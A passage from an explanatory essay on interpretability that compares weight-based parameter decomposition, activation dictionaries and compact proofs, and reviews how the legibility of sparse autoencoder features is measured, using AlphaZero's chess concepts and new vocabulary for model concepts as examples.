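where vᵢ is the direction that piece i reads and uᵢ is the direction it writes. If gᵢ is the importance of piece i on some input, from 0 to 1, then multiplying the piece by any number between gᵢ and 1 should leave the prediction alone. Training looks for the combination that does the most damage, and it also penalises the sum of the gᵢ (each raised to a power) so that few pieces count as important.

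This condition excludes some convenient fictions. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, so the method has to count both as important. The condition also works against feature splitting. Suppose the pieces are split like the earlier features "pet and cat" and "pet and dog". On a sentence about cats, the dog piece should be optional, but leaving it on would add the pet part a second time and change the output. Training therefore favours a separate piece for "pet".

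### Fewer weights per input

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They had 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Each piece contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the pieces that matter at a token contain, on average, 1% to 3% as many numbers as the full matrices.

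The saving is only per input, though. All 9,972 pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so if the data to be described are the weights, the decomposition may take more space than listing them directly. The case for it depends on counting the pieces used on each input, rather than all of them. That is closer to Dennett's gliders, which make prediction easier, than to his bar code.

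The pieces also don't yet describe the network faithfully. With only the important ones switched on, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability about a fifth lower. The worst combination of unimportant pieces found by a 20-step search changed the predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, but a 160-step search found one with a divergence of 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the result shows that many of the pieces classed as unimportant are unimportant in most combinations, not all.

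They also compared their pieces with transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Their method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and prediction loss when each method used its usual training objective, but not when they matched the objectives. Even then, their method was more robust to differences between training and evaluation.

### Weights and activations together

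Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that the weights alone don't determine how to split them. The algebra is on their side. If U holds the directions that the pieces write and V the directions they read, then for any invertible matrix R,

UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ),

and the right-hand side is a different set of pieces with the same sum. Something else has to choose between them. Bushnaq and colleagues use the effects of removing pieces, while Cao and colleagues use activations. They pair every piece with one feature of an activation dictionary, so that the piece is switched on exactly when the feature is active. Their loss adds two squared errors,

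‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²,

where y is the output of the weight matrix being split, r is the activation that the dictionary describes, and ŷ and r̂ are their reconstructions. A limit on the number of active features replaces the sparsity penalty.

To test whether the pieces made sense, they showed a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

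| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces paired with activation features | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a set of weight pieces | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method did no better or hardly better than guessing. Its inventors might have got better results, since Cao and colleagues trained it themselves, on one matrix per model. The transcoder's score on Qwen also suggests that the benefit comes from fitting what happens at the layer rather than from their way of pairing pieces with features.

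Pairing narrows the choice of pieces, but it also introduces the problem of choosing between competing activation dictionaries. If two dictionaries whose axes are rotated relative to each other fit the activations equally well, each can supply its own set of switches, and both sets might reproduce the layer's output equally well.

### Shorter proofs

A stricter approach asks what an explanation allows someone to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove statements of the form

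average accuracy ≥ b,

with b as high as possible and as few steps of calculation as possible.

The counterpart of the bit map here is a brute-force proof, which runs the network on every list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that is about 16.8 million runs. Someone who knows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it can check those two steps separately, without going through every list. Proof length in this sense counts steps rather than bits, so it is closer to Ladyman and Ross's logical depth than to MDL.

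Gross, Chan and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave better bounds. A false explanation can't yield a valid proof of a false bound, a safeguard that no description score offers. Requiring a proof rules out many loose explanations, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two explanations that support equally short proofs of the same bound, and a proof needn't mention features at all.

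"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies small errors with no apparent structure as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they nearly always cancel out. An SAE that leaves several per cent of the variance unexplained would create this problem, so for now the approach is an ideal that is hard to meet for language models.

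### What later layers read

Defenders of activation dictionaries argue that a later layer receives activations, not the weights that produced them, so anything it uses from earlier layers must be present in those activations. The experiments with seeds and with Qwen give this some support, since both sets of results improved when researchers required a close match to the network's internal activity.

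Critics reply that a direction can be available to later layers without being used by them. A random network's later layers also receive a direction for "trainers", but nothing they do with it was learned. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a dictionary is a different kind of function from the network, which makes it hard to tell which weights to edit or how the network will behave on unfamiliar text. As a proof of concept for their own approach, they used the pieces it produces to rewrite by hand the part of a model that predicts emotions.

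This seems right as a criticism of activations taken alone, but the result of splitting the weights still depends on the text. Researchers judge whether a component is needed by running the network on particular inputs, and they average the penalty for using many components over those inputs. If they used only English text, they would have little reason to separate the weights that handle French from those that handle German. Both methods therefore need the control that Heap and colleagues used, a network with random weights. If parameter decomposition also found a few plausible components per token in such a network, the same objection would apply to it as to activation dictionaries.

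## Compressible features and features people can understand

A decomposition could pass every test so far, including a comparison with a random network, and still have parts that nobody can understand. On Dennett's account, this wouldn't count against it, because rewriting a frame in hexadecimal hides the bar code pattern from people but doesn't remove it. Ladyman and Ross ask what a physically possible device could project, and the device needn't be a person.

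Interpretability researchers have mostly relied on human understanding instead. They look at the inputs on which a feature is active, and if they can say what those inputs have in common, they take this as a sign that the feature is real. This approach tests for legibility, which is how well people, or a model standing in for them, can say what a feature responds to and predict when it is active. A feature could be legible without saving bits, or the reverse.

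Ayonrinde and colleagues combine the two criteria by looking for the shortest description that satisfies a legibility constraint. Their constraint, independent additivity, is rather weak, because a dictionary of random directions also rebuilds activations by adding one vector per active feature, with no guarantee that anyone can say what a single direction stands for. They acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly, one should also describe each feature in ordinary language.

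Training an SAE directly for legibility would be difficult because ratings from people or language models are slow to collect and provide no gradient for adjusting the weights. Researchers therefore usually reward sparsity and hope that it is a good proxy for legibility.

### How researchers measure legibility

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the standard automatic measure in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it. A model then uses only the label to predict the feature's strength at every token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. When Cunningham and colleagues applied this measure to their dictionaries, a feature labelled as the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, labelled "legal terms and court case references", scored 0.19, and one with a vague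 label about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

Later methods give the judge an easier task, and some don't use labels at all.

| Method | What the judge receives | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A label and a passage | Predicts the feature's strength at each token |
| Detection | A label and a passage | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it |
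| Fuzzing | A label and a passage with some tokens marked | Decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature |
| Intruder detection | Five passages and no label | Picks the one that doesn't activate the feature |

Detection can give a perfect score to a label that identifies the right passages but the wrong words within them. Any method that uses labels can also underrate a feature because its label is bad. A labeller who sees only inputs may miss what a feature does if its main role is to affect the next token. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that such features are common in later layers.

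Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a feature can be interpretable even if people can't put its meaning briefly into words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively, well enough to tell which examples activate it. Their intruder test uses five passages, and the task is to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. They took the test themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. Another method, which needs much less computation, uses a small model to check whether the activating passages resemble one another. Its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.48, probably because it gives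 too little weight to the particular token that activates the feature.

The intruder test can still miss changes in meaning as a feature gets stronger or weaker. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model four passages from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and one from the weakest tenth. The model found the odd one out 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones, and a label based on the strongest examples may not describe the rest.

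### How far to trust the scores

A feature's score should stay about the same when the test is repeated with different passages. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives their results for Pythia 160M. Each number is the estimated share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and they consider anything below 0.5 poor.

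| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random sample of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Scores can reasonably differ somewhat between sources of text, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But they also differed between two general collections of web text. Together, these procedural choices accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did, on every measure and for both models tested.

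The mean detection score over about 250 features was steadier, ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text. A dictionary's average score may therefore be informative, but a single feature's score from one sample of passages is very weak evidence that people can understand the feature, and even weaker evidence that it is real.

A judge might also do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. In 91% of the passages that activate a feature, the strongest activation is at the centre token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. When he assumed random positions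 for the marks in non-activating passages, the rule was 88.0% accurate, and its advantage was no longer statistically clear.

The language models don't seem to have exploited this shortcut, although very few test items could have revealed it. Chen also cut passages at random points to remove the clue. One commercial model's predictions then had a correlation of 0.331 with the true strengths when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given labels from other features. So labels carry information about features, but a high fuzzing score doesn't show this unless researchers also report what a judge could score without the label.

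### Legibility, sparsity and reconstruction error

The earliest comparisons suggested that compressible features are also easier for people to understand. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that their sparse features had much higher simulation scores than single neurons, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared in the last.

The result for principal components should have made researchers doubt that features that compress data well are also easy to understand. For any given number of directions, principal components leave the smallest possible squared error if all of them can be active at once. They compress data very well in this sense, yet they were much less legible. The partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues tested are a further reason for doubt, because they compressed much worse than ordinary SAEs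 but were almost as easy to label.

Sparsity is more closely related to legibility. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often helps. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that two common types of SAE tended to have lower detection scores with 128 active features than with 32. A third type, trained to work at every sparsity up to 128 active features, scored almost the same at both settings and still had competitive reconstructions. The loss of legibility at a higher L0 may therefore be partly due to the training method.

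A dictionary can also be too sparse. *MedSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs for a model of medical images generally had features more specific to one class of image when they balanced sparsity and error better. At a very low L0, the features became less specific again.

A larger dictionary usually improves both label scores and reconstructions, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they went from about 4,000 features to 65,000. But identifying each active feature then takes 4 more bits, which adds 400 bits per token when 100 features are active. Label scores don't account for these extra bits, so they can keep rising after the total description starts getting longer. In most of the designs Karvonen and colleagues tested, larger dictionaries were also worse at isolating a concept in a few features.

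For images, the measures may not agree at all. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation to vision SAEs by having one model write a caption for each part of an image and another predict a feature's strength from the captions. Their scores did not correlate with the standard measures, which include sparsity, reconstruction error and the overlap between directions, and those measures did not correlate with one another either. Simulation scores for text are very noisy, so measurement error may explain some of the missing correlation, but the result is still poor support for using sparsity or reconstruction as a substitute for legibility.

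The most direct evidence of a conflict comes from *MetaSAEs* (2026), which describes an SAE trained with an extra penalty on features that are easy to break into parts. With 64 active features in both cases, the penalty raised the average fuzzing score, a measure of legibility, by 7.6% and the reconstruction error by 9.3%. If the 9.3% refers to squared error, correcting the difference in a layer of 768 neurons would take about 49 more bits per token. The gain in legibility was uneven, as only 51.6% of the paired comparisons favoured the new method.

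Legibility also modestly predicts how useful features are. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares SAEs by how legible they are and how well their features steer a language model's output. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the more legible of two randomly chosen SAEs would also be better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship weakened, and sometimes reversed, as more features were active.

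### Legible features that save few bits

Some features are easy to label but not worth including in a code. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention dictionaries with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Each may have a clear label, but together they explain little more than a single feature would.

Suppose "P" appears in 2% of tokens, spread evenly over 30 contexts. Recording when one general feature is active takes 0.141 bits per token. Recording when each of 30 separate features is active, one per context, takes 0.240 bits per token in total. In a layer of 512 neurons, storing the 29 extra directions takes about 238,000 more bits. These extra bits are wasted unless the narrow features make the reconstruction more accurate, and a legibility score would not reveal the waste.

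A single feature can also be easy to understand and still fail the compression test. If the earlier feature for Arabic script had saved only 10 bits instead of 60 on each token where it was active, its label would have been just as accurate, but including it would have lengthened the description by 48,985 bits.

Compression can also make features harder to understand. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature already covers. A feature for words that start with "S" might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. The simple label is then slightly wrong, and an accurate one needs a list of exceptions. Absorption can shorten a code, as it did when "bird" and "other animal" took fewer bits than the more natural "animal" and "bird".

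### AlphaZero's chess concepts

A feature can be useful before anyone has a word for it. The best evidence comes from chess, where a program can play better than any person and people can test whether they have learned from it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v in its activations that distinguished them, by solving

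minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line of play and z⁻ the corresponding one from a rejected line. Minimising the sum favours directions that use few neurons. (When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.)

They filtered the results twice. First, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept and checked whether it made better choices in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only directions they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's own games than from games between strong human players, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

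Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Each saw 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the second set of puzzles may have been easier and no comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions. The researchers did make that comparison with the weaker program, which learned a concept much faster from relevant positions than from random ones.

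One concept involved improving the placement of one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's pieces, and exploiting tactical weaknesses. People can partly describe it in ordinary language, but the description is too vague to determine the right move. The grandmasters learned from examples instead, which fits Paulo and Belrose's view that someone can understand a feature without being able to state its meaning briefly.

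The study provides less support for compression. Schut and colleagues fitted each direction to distinguish good lines of play from bad ones, and didn't test whether the direction shortened a description of AlphaZero's activations. The useful directions they found had no existing names, but those directions may or may not be compressible features.

### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for concepts like these, and that familiar words can mislead. Researchers found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would remind people that the neuron's activity may differ from human judgements of sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

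As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors that represent those words. People could put one of these words in a prompt to get longer or more varied answers. Another word stood for whatever the model itself rates as a good response. This shows that a new word can give people some control over a model, but not that they understand the concept behind the word. The grandmasters needed examples, and a name alone would not have helped them.

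Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept if the description can be very long. But they object that nobody can think or talk efficiently with such descriptions, just as conversation would be hard if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one.

This is an argument about code length. Suppose a concept takes a paragraph of 600 characters to explain, or 4,800 bits at 8 bits per character. Using the paragraph twice takes 9,600 bits, while defining an eight-letter word once and using it twice takes 4,992. A new word is worth adding to the codebook if people will use it often enough.

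### Legibility as compression for a human reader

The same reasoning suggests a way to reconcile the two criteria. Perhaps a legible feature is simply one that has a short description in human language. Imagine a reader who already has the text and wants to know which tokens activate a feature. The sender can transmit a label, let the reader guess, and then correct the mistakes. The total is

bits for the label + bits to correct the reader's guesses.

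The feature for Arabic script makes a convenient example, as its on-off record takes 80,793 bits without a label.

| Label | Tokens the reader picks | Of these, correct | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80,793 |
| "Arabic script" | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,165 |
| "non-Latin scripts" | 40,000 | 10,000 | 32,587 |

The accurate label removes nearly 90% of the bits. The broader one covers every active token, but the reader has to be told about 30,000 wrong guesses. Neither label would save any bits for a reader who didn't know what the scripts look like.

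On this account, simulation and detection scores are rough measures of how many corrections the reader needs. A feature with many exceptions is hard to understand because it needs a long label or many corrections. Expertise matters because experts can do more with a short label, as strong chess players can with a position from a real game.

But a dictionary shortens the description of the activations, while a label shortens the description of one feature's activity for someone who has the text. A feature for "P" in a particular context can have a label that does this well, yet do badly at shortening the description of the activations. So the two criteria can disagree even when legibility is treated as compression and both are measured in the same units.

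One could require features to be both compressible and understandable by asking how well a reader could rebuild the activations from the features' labels and the text alone. Paulo and Belrose report a similar attempt, in which predictions based on the features' meanings replaced the features' true strengths while the network ran. The results were mostly negative. For now, the labels leave out too much of what the features do, even when people find the labels convincing.

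On this account, there is also a good deal of truth in the view that the choice of description language decides which features count. English has short expressions for "Arabic script" and "legal citation" because people often need to talk about them. A reader with a different vocabulary would find other features easy to understand in the same network, and neither that reader nor an English speaker would be mistaken.

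The usual reply is that changing the language adds only a constant to the description length. For human readers, that constant is the effort of learning the new language. A few puzzles may be enough for a grandmaster, but a beginner might need years of chess first, and nobody could memorise 16,384 unfamiliar directions. This effort often determines whether a person with limited time can understand the features.

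A realist can accept this by using legibility only to choose among features that have passed some other test of reality. Legibility would still be weak evidence that a feature is real. Human words pick out regularities that people have found useful, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so a feature with a short label probably matches some real pattern in the text. But random networks also have legible features, so the network may not have learned to use that pattern. Failure to find a label is even weaker evidence that a feature isn't real, since AlphaZero was already using its plans before anyone could explain them to a grandmaster.
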